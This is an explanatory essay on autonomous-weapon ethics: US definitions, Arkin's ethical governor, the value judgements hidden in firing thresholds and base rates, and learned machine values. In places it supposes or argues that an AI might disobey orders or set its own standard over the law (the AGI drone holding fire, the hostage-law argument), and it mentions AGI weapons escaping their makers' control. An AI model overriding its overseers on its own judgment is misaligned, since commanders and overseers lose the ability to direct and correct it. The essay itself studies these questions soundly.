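# Who should define ethical action for autonomous weapons, and whether building AGI as a weapon is morally different from building other weapons

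## What the two questions ask

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, chiefly for air and missile defence, and drones in the Russia-Ukraine war can now spot and pursue some targets by themselves. A soldier who aims a rifle at someone has to decide whether shooting that person is right. When the weapon picks the target, its software still follows some standard for when to fire, which someone or something supplied, on purpose or by accident. Philosophers, lawyers, soldiers and engineers disagree about who should supply it. The main candidates are the engineers who build the weapon, the machine itself, the people who use force, and states acting through law.

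The second question is whether a state that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a weapon is doing something morally different from building a tank or a bomb. AGI means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at or above human level. Building one as a weapon might be worse, no different, or easier to justify. The answer depends partly on whether making weapons is wrong in the first place.

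### What makes a weapon autonomous

Most discussions start from an American definition. Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* traces the most common wording to a 2012 Pentagon directive. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Under the Directive, a person may switch the weapon on, watch it and even override it, and the system still counts as autonomous as long as it could continue without more input.

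The Directive distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may do nearly everything else alone, including tracking the target, choosing when to fire and steering itself to the target. The Bumblebee, an AI-powered drone used in Ukraine, seems to be semi-autonomous. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, a human picks the target and the drone can then complete the attack, including the final strike.

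So the definition depends on what the operator does, and hardly at all on how intelligent the machine is. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of the US Congress, makes this point explicitly. Some autonomous weapons use no AI. The difference between a semi-autonomous and an autonomous weapon can be very small. The Directive counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a "specific target group", but not a particular model of tank. A commander who fires a homing missile at a column that scouts have found is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If she sends it into a valley to hit any tank of a certain model, she is using an autonomous one, though the hardware could be much the same.

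There is no internationally agreed definition, and part of the trouble is breadth. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) finds variations of the American wording in the definitions of the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, and notes that it takes in quite mundane systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists four kinds that can already select and engage targets under defined conditions:

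- the Phalanx gun
- the US Navy's Aegis combat system
- the Patriot air defence system
- loitering munitions of the Harpy class, which circle an area until they find something to hit

Yet Transformer says that none of the newer systems it surveys, in Ukraine and elsewhere, is fully autonomous, because humans still take part somewhere between finding the target and striking it. That test is much stricter than the Directive's, and almost any weapon would fail it, since a person has to launch it. A treaty banning autonomous weapons in the broad sense would ban guns that protect ships from missiles, while one using the strict sense might not ban any weapon now in service.

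Governments also disagree about what to call the human role. According to an article on the Australian Army's site The Cove, the United Kingdom uses "appropriate human oversight", NATO uses "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and 42 states called in September 2025 for "meaningful human control". This last term means roughly that people understand, direct and can stop a weapon well enough for its acts to count as theirs. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that delegations at talks in Geneva in March 2026 were still sharply divided over binding language on judgment and control.

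The American phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that it has lacked a clear definition and describes a Senate draft meant to supply one. Horowitz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the phrase does not require a human to approve each shot, although many people think it does. A commander can exercise human judgment earlier, when deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and the machine can do the rest.

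All of this wording may change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from June 2026 to update the Directive and ordered yearly reviews after.

### What the law already requires

The law of armed conflict, the treaty and customary rules that bind fighters in war, already applies to autonomous weapons, so nobody has to invent a standard from nothing. The news outlet Anews, explaining the Geneva negotiations in November 2026, singled out three duties under this law: distinction, proportionality and precaution.

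Distinction means that an attacker may target only fighters and military objects, never civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan and carry out an attack to take every feasible step to check the target and spare civilians.

Some of these duties are harder to hand to a computer than others. Distinction is harder than the classification that image-recognition software does, because a person's status in war often depends on what he is doing and what he intends. Proportionality requires comparing civilian deaths with military advantage, and the law provides no unit for measuring both. Precaution depends on what else the attacker could have done, such as waiting, looking from another angle, or choosing a smaller bomb.

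### Three tasks in one phrase

"Defining ethical action" covers at least three separate jobs: setting the standard for what is permitted, encoding it in a form a machine can use, and applying it to a particular person at a particular place and time. Much of the argument over who should define ethics for weapons goes wrong because the two sides are talking about different jobs.

In one plausible arrangement, each job goes to someone different. Legislators and treaty-makers set the standard when they forbid attacks on civilians. Commanders narrow it with rules of engagement, which are orders on when their units may use force. Engineers encode the result, perhaps as a map of places the weapon must never strike and a firing threshold, which is how probable it must be that a target is lawful before the weapon may attack. The weapon applies all this in the air, though the commander has already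 applied some of it by choosing the area and the hour.

Other arrangements are possible. If engineers train a system on thousands of past decisions by officers, no engineer writes down the rule, and much of the encoding happens inside the machine. A machine that worked out for itself what is permissible would also be setting the standard. The jobs can overlap, too. Choosing a threshold of 0.9 over 0.99 determines how much risk of killing the wrong person is acceptable, even though it looks like a technical adjustment. An engineer who chooses the threshold by herself has therefore set part of the standard.

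The Directive divides the work in much this way. The Department of Defense assigns the design of the weapons to the military services, requires lawyers to review them, and tells commanders and operators to use them with appropriate care and according to the law of war. It leaves a small part to the machine, which must break off or request more input if it cannot finish an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its operators intended.

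There is a little evidence on how well a standard carries over from one job to the next. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials working on ten military AI projects. The Pentagon had circulated six tenets of responsible AI in 2021. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their projects' requirements did not align with those tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, some were at an early stage, and the tenets came in a memo, which has less force than a department instruction. Most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but a principle left out of a project's requirements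 is unlikely to be built into its software.

### How ethics can enter a machine

In his 2006 paper *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics*, the philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical agent to sort machines by their relation to ethics.

An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose effects matter morally, whether or not its makers considered ethics. One example is a simple landmine, which explodes under a soldier or a child and has no mechanism for telling them apart.

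An implicit ethical agent is a machine designed so that it tends to avoid certain wrongs, although it contains no representation of right and wrong. A mine that disarms itself after 30 days would qualify, as would a loitering munition that aborts when it drifts outside its assigned area.

An explicit ethical agent represents ethical categories or rules and computes with them. The standard example among weapons is a drone fitted with an ethical governor. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed this software component to check each lethal act against encoded constraints and block any that violate them.

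Moor's last class, the full ethical agent, makes moral judgments, can justify them, and has the features we usually think this requires, such as consciousness, intentions and free will. An ordinary adult human is one. No existing weapon is anything like this, but a weapon that was a full ethical agent could understand an order to shoot prisoners, refuse it because it was wrong, and answer for the refusal.

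Autonomy, as the Directive defines it, is separate from Moor's scale of ethical agency. The Phalanx can choose and shoot at a target without human input, yet it is at most an implicit ethical agent. A drone whose human pilot takes every shot could carry an ethical governor that sometimes blocks him, which would make it an explicit ethical agent with no autonomy over targets. So giving a weapon more independence does not make it more or less ethical. Moor's classes also reveal little about who set the ethical standard, and a governor may consistently apply rules that a committee chose badly.

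### AGI and AGI weapons

Definitions of AGI differ mainly in which kinds of work a system must do and how reliably it must do them. By late 2026 the strongest AI models matched or beat specialists on many tests of mathematics, programming and computer security, but people still had to direct and check much of the models' longer work. People still disagree about whether any of these models is AGI.

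An AGI weapon is an AGI that someone builds, trains or adapts mainly to harm, defeat or coerce an enemy, whether it controls arms, cyber operations or strategy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the AI company Anthropic says that American security agencies use its models for work including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Such use would not by itself make a general-purpose AGI an AGI weapon, but a version retrained to run a bombing campaign would be one. As of April 2026, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model (one of the most capable general models) inside an autonomous weapon.

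An AGI weapon therefore need not be an autonomous weapon in the Directive's sense. It might have no gun or airframe. It could plan a war from a data centre, or break into the computers that run an enemy's power grid, which would fall outside the Directive because the Directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities. An AGI weapon could also direct thousands of cheap drones, each with just enough software on board to steer.

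Someone who asks whether building an AGI weapon is morally different from building earlier weapons could have several differences in mind. An AGI weapon might do more harm, escape its makers' control, or give a few people too much power. It might also differ in kind. Unlike a rifle, an AGI might conceivably be a moral agent, a being that can act for moral reasons and be held to account, or a moral patient, a being that can itself be wronged.

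### A man with a long object

In an imaginary case, a drone's camera shows a man carrying a long object beside an occupied house. The drone's software gives a probability of 0.9 that he is a fighter. He then puts the object down.

If an operator had picked out this man beforehand, the drone would be semi-autonomous. If she had instead sent it to look for armed men in the district, it would be autonomous, and its software would decide whether to attack him. The drone may attack if its firing threshold is 0.85 but not if it is 0.95. If the software's estimate of 0.9 is accurate, about ten of every hundred men who look like this to the software are civilians. The estimate covers only distinction, and doesn't account for the family in the house, which is a matter of proportionality, or for whether the drone could circle for another minute, which is a matter of precaution.

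Putting the object down could change the probability that he is a fighter. A probability of 0.9 means odds of nine to one. If civilians in his position were three times as likely as fighters to put down what they were carrying, the odds would fall to three to one and the probability to 0.75. The factor of three is made up, and it's not obvious where anyone would get the real figure. But the gesture could also matter in a way that this probability can't capture. If he is surrendering, the law protects him even if he is certainly a fighter, but it does not protect a fighter who is just resting his arms. For the software to treat these cases differently, either someone must have thought of surrender, decided what counts as a sign of it, and turned that into something a camera can detect, or the machine must be able to work it out itself.

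If an AGI controlled the drone, it might recognise what the gesture meant and hold fire despite orders to shoot. Whether that would be a malfunction, disobedience or the right thing to do depends on who was entitled to set the standard and on what kind of thing its makers had built.

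## The case for rules written by engineers

Ronald Arkin, the Georgia Institute of Technology roboticist who developed the ethical governor, has made the best-known case for building the ethical standard into the weapon's software. He proposed the research to the US Army in 2006. Communications of the ACM reports that he received $300,000 over three years, far less than any of his earlier defence grants. The money paid for an opinion survey, a design for an artificial "conscience", and a prototype that ran in simulation. The work is old by AI standards, but it is detailed enough to show which values someone had to program in.

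The publisher of Arkin's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* quotes his hypothesis that "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can". Arkin doesn't expect robots to be perfect, but he thinks they are worth building if they would harm fewer civilians than soldiers do in comparable circumstances.

### Soldiers as the benchmark

The argument starts from how badly soldiers sometimes behave. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, relies on a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office, which surveyed soldiers and marines deployed to Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, meaning that they had hit or kicked someone, or damaged property, when they had no need to. Some 17% agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade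 or to get important information, and just under 10% said that their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission. On several questions the report gave separate figures for the two services:

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
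| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels, and those who had lost a team member committed more violations. Most of these troops had received ethics training. Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect normal human beings to follow the laws of war amid the horror of the battlefield.

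Arkin argues that a machine could lack several of the causes. It would feel no anger or desire for revenge, and it could combine more sensor data and intelligence reports than a person can take in. It might also avoid scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin thinks this contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Most importantly, a machine need not protect itself. A robot could wait to see whether a man is holding a rifle or a shovel and risk only its own destruction, while a soldier who waited might die.

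I would give the survey less weight than Arkin does, even if its numbers are accurate. It has no data on machines. It mostly measures attitudes, and its category of mistreatment mixes kicks with broken property, so it doesn't show how often soldiers kill unlawfully, which is the rate a robot would have to beat. Arkin also lists causes of atrocity that come from above the soldier, such as unclear orders, pressure for a high body count, and the belief that killing civilians helps to win the war. Using a robot that feels no anger would not stop a commander who wants those deaths.

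The self-preservation argument is better, but it mainly supports uncrewed weapons, including drones flown by pilots who are safe on another continent. Arkin acknowledges that abuses have occurred with remotely piloted drones too, so taking the operator out of danger has not been enough to prevent them.

Whether robots are "better than people" depends on what is measured. A robot that makes half as many mistakes per attack, in a war with three times as many attacks, kills one and a half times as many innocent people. Respondents to Arkin's own opinion survey had a similar worry. His final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), records that 69% thought robots would make wars easier to start. It also records that 66% wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, so merely beating soldiers would not have satisfied them. The sample was narrow,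 since the typical respondent was a Western man in his twenties or thirties who knew a lot about computers. Military respondents and policymakers were more in favor than the others of holding robots and soldiers to equal standards.

### Encoding the law without inventing it

Arkin is clear that the engineer's job is to translate existing rules, not to decide whom a weapon may kill. Those rules are already set out in treaties such as the Geneva Conventions and in rules of engagement.

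Arkin, Wagner and Duncan accept in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that a robot which follows a set of policies enforces "a particular morality", but they argue that this morality comes from international conventions. Engineers only encode the standard that states and commanders set.

This division of labour is attractive. Governments have argued over the law of armed conflict for decades, so it has had more scrutiny than a software team's opinions. Engineers also do not have to settle moral philosophy, a problem Arkin has since approached in other settings. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes a project on how robots might reconcile the different answers that rival ethical theories give. The weapons software did not have to do this, provided the treaties and orders did contain the answers.

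### How the software works

The central component is the ethical governor, which Arkin named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds. It sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapons that would carry it out. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, defines the set of lethal responses the robot could make in a given situation and the subset that satisfies every ethical constraint. The governor allows a proposed response only if it is in that subset. Otherwise, it substitutes an acceptable alternative or no action, and shows the operator which constraint the attack would have broken.

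The constraints are of two types. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and obligations come from the rules of engagement alone. Each is a small record containing a description in English, its legal origin, a flag that turns it on or off, and a logical formula that a computer can evaluate. Sensor readings and mission data go through a separate step that turns them into statements such as "the target is inside the designated kill zone". The software then tests the proposed attack in this order:

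1. It checks whether it has identified the target with enough certainty. If it hasn't, the robot may not fire, though it may manoeuvre for a better look.
2. It checks every active prohibition, and a single violation blocks the attack. If a target it had already identified has surrendered or is wounded, it reclassifies him as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner.
3. It looks for at least one obligation that calls for the attack. The robot leaves alone a lawful target that no order covers.
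4. It searches for a proportionate way to attack. A collateral-damage estimator compares weapons, aiming patterns and release points, looking for a combination likely to destroy the target with as little other damage as possible. If it finds none that is acceptable, the robot holds fire.

The third step is stricter than the law, which permits attacks on enemy fighters without requiring them. A weakness of the second step is that a prohibition blocks an attack only if the software has evidence that it applies. If the sensors miss the hospital, or fail to recognise raised hands as surrender, the formula comes out false and the attack goes ahead. So the governor's surrender branch would help the man with the long object only if the sensors recognised his gesture.

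Arkin's team also built an "ethical adaptor" to respond to mistakes. It keeps a running score that they call guilt, though they state that the robot feels nothing. After each strike, the robot compares the actual damage with what it had predicted. If the damage was worse, the score rises, and it cannot fall during the mission. As the score passes successive thresholds, the software disables the weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum score, it disables all of them until someone reviews the mission, unless an operator overrides it.

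In one simulated mission the robot bombs an enemy unit, having predicted no civilian harm. Two noncombatants die and a nearby building is badly damaged. The team's formula adds up four weighted terms, for friendly casualties, noncombatant casualties, noncombatant casualties beyond what the target justified, and excess damage to buildings. It then scales the total by 0.75 because the mission is of medium importance:

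0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

There were no friendly casualties, so that term drops out. The new score disables the bombs. The robot attacks a second target with missiles, kills more civilians than it estimated, reaches the maximum score of 100, and loses the use of all its weapons.

The last component, the responsibility advisor, presents the operator with each obligation in plain English before a mission. She must accept them one at a time and then type her name. She can instantly stop the weapon from firing without anyone else's approval. To make it fire against the governor's veto, two people must authorise the override separately, and the system sends a record to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wiser to omit this second kind of override, so that the system can err only by holding fire. Even then, it could wrongly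 fire on a hospital that its sensors missed.

### The funeral

The team's best-known test scenario is based on a real event. In September 2006 the Associated Press reported that the American military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. In the simulation, an unmanned aircraft with permission to attack groups of enemy soldiers detects such a group in a cemetery inside its kill zone. The robot's basic control software proposes an attack, as the researchers had programmed it to do for any enemy it identified.

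The governor collects evidence and checks it against the prohibitions. One forbids attacks on cultural property, and the programmers had classed cemeteries as cultural landmarks, so the software blocks the attack and reports the reason to the human commander.

The software did what its designers intended and gave an explanation that a commander could check. Arkin values such explanations highly. In an interview with Weng (2017), published as *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, he contrasts explicit logic with neural networks, which may give good results without explaining them. But the simulation gave the governor the two facts that are hardest to establish, that these people were fighters and that the place was a cemetery. It tested a program's ability to apply a rule to facts it already has, which few people doubted.

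The encoded rule's English description prohibits attacks on cultural property, but its logical formula blocks an attack whenever an identified target is within some proximity of a cultural landmark. These are different rules, because shooting a fighter beside a mosque need not be an attack on the mosque. The treaty does not specify a distance, so somebody translating the rule into logic had to decide that nearness was the right test and how near was too near. Those decisions changed whom the machine would treat as lawful to kill. A larger distance protects more mourners and monuments, but it also gives fighters a larger area to hide in.

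### What nobody has tested

All the demonstrations in Arkin's final report took place in simulation. He told Weng that he never intended the system for the field and hoped others might use its core ideas. He had given the work to the Defense Department but, as Communications of the ACM reported, got little or no feedback, so it was unclear whether the military meant to adopt any of it.

The biggest gap is perception. Arkin and colleagues assumed that a robot could tell fighters from civilians and accurately measure its own uncertainty, which they admitted was beyond the state of the art in most situations. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, mainly through neural networks, but a modern governor would probably have to apply its transparent rules to the output of a network that nobody can fully inspect.

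Arkin also wanted to limit such weapons to narrow jobs, such as clearing a building or countering snipers, in high-intensity fighting between states. He thought them unsuited to modern counterinsurgency. He did not try to encode all of the laws of war, and he ruled out machine learning in the field because he feared that a robot would start to generalise about whom it could target. The project ended around 2010, and he later adapted the governor for robots that help people with Parkinson's disease get on with their carers.

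Some military writers still prefer Arkin's starting point. *Just War Tradition and Ethical Frameworks* (Bain, 2026), a paper for an ethics symposium at the US Army's staff college, distinguishes weapons that follow predetermined criteria from weapons that would construct their own ethics. Bain notes that no current weapon can construct its own ethics, and he prefers to rely on the existing principles. His paper supports Arkin's view of where the rules should come from, but it offers no software and does not test whether the rules keep their meaning when translated into code.

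### The value judgement inside a firing threshold

Even if the translation were perfect, the first step of the governor's test would still require the robot to be certain enough about its target, and someone has to decide how certain is enough.

The weapon can make two mistakes. It can kill a person who is not a lawful target, or it can let a fighter go. Count the harm of letting a fighter go as 1, and the harm of a wrongful killing as L. Let p be the probability that the person is a fighter. If the weapon fires, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If it holds, the expected loss is p. Firing gives the smaller loss when (1 − p) × L < p, and rearranging this gives

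p > L/(L + 1).

The right-hand side is the firing threshold. For the drone that gives the man with the long object a probability of 0.9 of being a fighter, everything depends on L:

| Harm of a wrongful killing, in missed fighters (L) | Firing threshold | What the drone does at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Fires |
| 4 | 0.80 | Fires |
| 20 | 0.952 | Holds |
| 99 | 0.99 | Holds |

The sensors, the software and the man are the same in every row, and the decision changes at L = 9. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 means treating a wrongful death as 99 times as bad as a missed fighter, instead of 9 times. An engineer who picks 0.9 because it worked well in trials has chosen L = 9, perhaps without noticing.

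Any weapon that fires on less than certainty behaves as though someone had put a finite number, L, on an innocent life, even if everyone refused to choose one. As L grows without limit, the threshold for firing approaches 1, and the weapon never fires.

The formula also makes Arkin's point about self-preservation more exact. A frightened soldier may die if he fails to shoot a fighter, so a wrongful killing weighs less by comparison. That makes L smaller, and he shoots on weaker evidence. Less is at stake when a robot waits, so its commanders can set a higher threshold. But they don't have to, and they may be reluctant to lose an expensive aircraft.

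This model is crude. It treats all missed fighters alike, though one may be about to attack a convoy and another may be on his way home. It also leaves out waiting, which may be better than firing or giving up if the drone can safely circle for another minute. Arkin's robot can look again when its estimate is below the threshold, but once the estimate is above it, nothing in the first step makes the robot keep looking, even if another look would have almost no downside. Even the drone with L = 4, which would have killed the man a minute earlier, holds fire after he puts the object down and the probability falls to 0.75.

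The law does not give a value for L. The 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it doesn't specify how much doubt. An engineer who translates the rule faithfully still has to ask someone for that value.

### The same software in a crowd

A threshold is only as good as the probability it is compared with, and that probability depends on where the weapon is used. Suppose a drone searches a town where 20 of 1,000 people are fighters. Its classifier flags 95% of fighters (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of civilians (its specificity). Most people would call this classifier 95% accurate.

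It flags 19 of the 20 fighters and 5% of the 980 civilians, which is 49 people. A flag is therefore right for 19 of 68 people, or about 28% of the time. Firing at everyone flagged would minimise expected loss only if L were below about 0.39, which would mean that killing a civilian is less than half as bad as letting a fighter go. I doubt anyone would defend that value in public.

On a front line where 500 of the 1,000 people are fighters, the same classifier would flag 475 fighters and 25 civilians, so 95% of its flags would be right. For even 90% of its flags to be right in the town, at the same sensitivity, it could wrongly flag only two of the 980 civilians, a specificity of about 99.8%.

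The drone's estimate of 0.9 for the man with the long object could be wrong in the same way. If engineers calibrated the software on footage in which half the people were fighters, an image that correctly scored 0.9 there should score only about 0.16 in the town, other things being equal. The software would still report 0.9 unless someone had adjusted it for the town's different share of fighters.

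This is a good reason for Arkin's restriction to high-intensity war between states, where a larger share of the people in the target area are likely to be fighters. It also limits what engineers can promise. They can measure sensitivity and specificity in a laboratory, but the commander who chooses the district largely determines how many of the flags are wrong.

Armed forces have also had this trouble when people were in control. Bell (2025), a paper by a fellow of the US Army War College, finds recurring difficulties with discrimination (another word for distinction) and proportionality in three older practices: unrestricted submarine warfare, anti-personnel landmines and "signature" drone strikes. In a signature strike, the attacker targets people because their behaviour fits a pattern, without knowing who they are.

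### Putting numbers on proportionality

Even if the man is a fighter, the proportionality test requires weighing the expected harm to the family in the house against the military advantage of the attack. The two have no common unit. The harm is a number of deaths and injuries, while the advantage may be a destroyed radio or an hour's delay to an enemy column.

Arkin has two replies. He told Weng that a human assigns the military necessity of the target, so the software never has to work out what a destroyed radio is worth. It estimates the harm and checks whether that falls within acceptable limits for a target of that importance. His second reply is that much of what the software does requires no comparison of civilian harm with military value. If two release points would destroy the same convoy, it picks the one that would kill fewer civilians. Arkin and colleagues take this principle from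 the philosopher Michael Walzer, who argues that an attacker must actively try to reduce civilian harm rather than merely tolerate it as a side effect.

The second reply is sound but limited. A computer can compare thousands of release points while a pilot considers two or three, and this could save lives without settling any philosophical question. The software still has to add up different kinds of damage, however. The prototype's code combined casualties and structural damage into a single quantity called "carnage", which requires deciding how much weight to give each.

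Even the least bad attack may be impermissible, so the prototype used a table to decide whether to allow it. The table rated military necessity from 1 to 5 and collateral damage as none, low, medium or high. A target rated 1 justified no collateral damage, a 2 justified low damage, and a 5 justified high damage. In one simulation, a convoy stood near a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi. The software found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, and it permitted the attack even though the people in the taxi might die.

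The researchers described the table's values as purely hypothetical, so it would be unfair to treat them as recommendations, but the table's structure is open to criticism. It permits any level of damage for a target rated 5, an exemption the law does not allow. A commander could therefore switch the check off by rating every target 5. Engineers could add a ceiling, but someone would then have to decide how many deaths it allows.

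The guilt score contains similar judgements. In the test settings, a friendly casualty has infinite weight, so it disables every weapon at once, while a noncombatant casualty has a weight of 1 if it falls within what the target justifies. On a mission of medium importance, it would take 134 such deaths to disable every weapon. The score also depends on the mission's importance. The two deaths and the damaged building that added 57.75 would have added 77 on a mission of low importance and 38.5 on one of high importance. Arkin and colleagues write that the designer assigned these weights "arbitrarily", as placeholders. That was sensible for a proof of concept, but a deployed weapon would need real values, which no treaty contains.

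In Arkin's defence, commanders have no common unit for harms and advantages either, and they order attacks anyway. A written table would at least let lawyers, legislators and the public object to the trade-off before anyone dies, whereas a commander's sense of proportion is hard to inspect. But a table can't account for the particular case as a commander deciding about one house can, because it applies to thousands of houses that the people who wrote it never saw. Some critics go further and argue that moral judgement cannot be codified at all, in which case no improvement to the table would help. Even if they are wrong, the software can compare harms and advantages only after people have assigned values to them.

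### Who may choose the numbers

Engineers are not elected, and training in robotics gives them no special insight into how many missed fighters one innocent life is worth. If the weapon kills the man with the long object at L = 4 but spares him at L = 20, it is hard to see why a contractor's preference should decide which value to use.

The closest Arkin comes to a reply is that the engineer should not make the choice. His design lets someone set the certainty threshold before each mission. Arkin and colleagues want the system to explain to the operator how it determines who is a fighter and how it will keep its response proportionate. They also place great responsibility on the people who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them into code. On this view, a defence ministry could fix L, or a range for it, and engineers would have no right to change it.

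I think this answers most of the objection, provided the people with authority choose the number. They may not want to, because "take appropriate care" is easier for a minister to sign than "one civilian equals twenty fighters". The software needs a value, so if nobody above the engineers supplies one, it will run on whatever placeholder the engineers entered.

Engineers would make some of the choices in any case, because nobody could list them all in advance. Ministers can order L = 20, but they are unlikely to specify how near a cemetery is too near, which gestures count as surrender, or what share of the people in the calibration footage should be fighters. Each of these can matter as much as L. For example, changing the footage can turn the same 0.9 into 0.16, and a drone that had held fire at L = 20 would then hold fire even at L = 1.

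Arkin's argument also supports encoded rules much better than it supports autonomy. Most of the governor's benefits come from its power to block an attack, and it could block a human pilot's attack just as well. Arkin and colleagues say that the responsibility advisor might work for remotely operated robots too, and that the system could warn an operator in direct control about violations and require a second pull of the trigger. Software unaffected by anger would then check an angry pilot's decision to fire, and a person would still review a mistaken estimate of 0.9 before any attack.

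## The case for letting the machine work out what is ethical

Arkin's governor can apply only the rules that people gave it. The alternative is a weapon that works out for itself what is permissible, including in situations its makers never thought about. No armed force has announced such a weapon. But large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn from vast amounts of text and already make moral judgments about cases that nobody described to them in advance. Researchers have also put some of them in charge of simulated wars.

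### Where written rules run out

Since 2022, Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones by following them on foot across the lines. A programmer translating the 1977 Additional Protocol into code in Arkin's time would probably have listed raised hands and a white flag as signs of surrender, but not following a drone. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, opposes autonomous weapons but agrees that nobody could fill such gaps in advance, because the programmer would have to foresee every type of scenario and know the right response to each.

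Judgement might handle new situations better than fixed rules. A soldier who understands why the law protects people who surrender can recognise a form of surrender she has never seen. Something similar happened in image recognition, where systems that learned from examples overtook systems that ran on hand-written rules. Anthropic makes a similar argument about general-purpose models, telling Fortune (2026) that they need to "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules" to cope with novel situations. The Decoder reports the company's example of a rule that can backfire, which is to recommend professional help whenever someone discusses an emotional topic. A model trained on that rule may end up following procedure instead of helping people.

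A more ambitious argument is that the makers' standards may be wrong. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg accepted that an occupying army could lawfully execute hostages in some circumstances. The Fourth Geneva Convention banned hostage-taking a year later. A machine built to follow the law of 1948 would have kept executing hostages until someone updated it. Today's law presumably contains errors too, and it would be perverse to make a machine repeat them if it were wise enough to recognize them.

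These arguments support very different amounts of independence. The example of the surrendering soldiers supports letting a machine apply a standard that people have set, while the hostage example supports letting it set the standard itself. Letting it set the standard requires much better evidence, because a machine that departs from the law could improve on the law or could be mistaken.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs

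The ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen sorted the ways of building a moral machine in their book *Moral Machines* (2009).

A top-down designer starts with an ethical theory or code and turns it into a program, as Arkin did with the laws of war. Bellaby lists other candidates, and each has trouble with the case of the man with the long object. A utilitarian program would add up the good and bad consequences of killing him, but those extend to the family in the house, the battle and the rest of the war, with no obvious place to stop counting. A program based on Kant's absolute duties could stall if a duty to protect comrades clashed with a duty to spare him. The philosopher W. D. Ross allowed for such clashes by treating duties as binding unless a stronger one overrides them, but he left the weighing to intuition, which the program lacks. The theories also recommend different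 actions, so somebody has to choose between them before any programming starts.

A bottom-up designer specifies no ethical theory. The machine learns from examples, reward and correction, somewhat as a child does. Trainers could show the drone thousands of past engagements and reward it for holding fire when the person was a civilian or had surrendered. It might pick up cues that no programmer would have listed, but it might also pick up the wrong ones. If most of the men in the footage who put something down were near houses, the drone could learn to spare men near houses, and then shoot a soldier who lays down his rifle in an open field. As Bellaby points out, a machine that extrapolates is making its best guess, which gets less reliable the further the case is from its training.

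Wallach and Allen expected that a good moral machine would need both rules and learning. They thought virtues were a natural way to combine the two, because people can describe a virtue in words but have to acquire it through practice. A hybrid drone could use learned judgement to recognise surrender and follow a fixed rule never to attack someone who has surrendered. As with Arkin's governor, the rule would protect people only if the drone recognised their surrender, but learned judgement might let it recognise far more cases.

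### How a language model gets its values

Large language models have become the main example of a machine with learned values. The developer first trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. This teaches it a great deal about what people have said on moral questions, from sermons to war propaganda, but doesn't settle which of those views to act on.

In the usual next stage, people compare pairs of answers and say which is better. The developer trains a second system, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices. A common formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

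1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If 90% of raters prefer answer A, the formula fits when A's score is ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than the other answer's. The gap would be the same whether the 90% were right or shared a prejudice. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers.

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced much of the human rating with written principles that people write and the model interprets. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. A model also judges which of two answers better fits a principle, and the developer uses those judgements to train the reward model.

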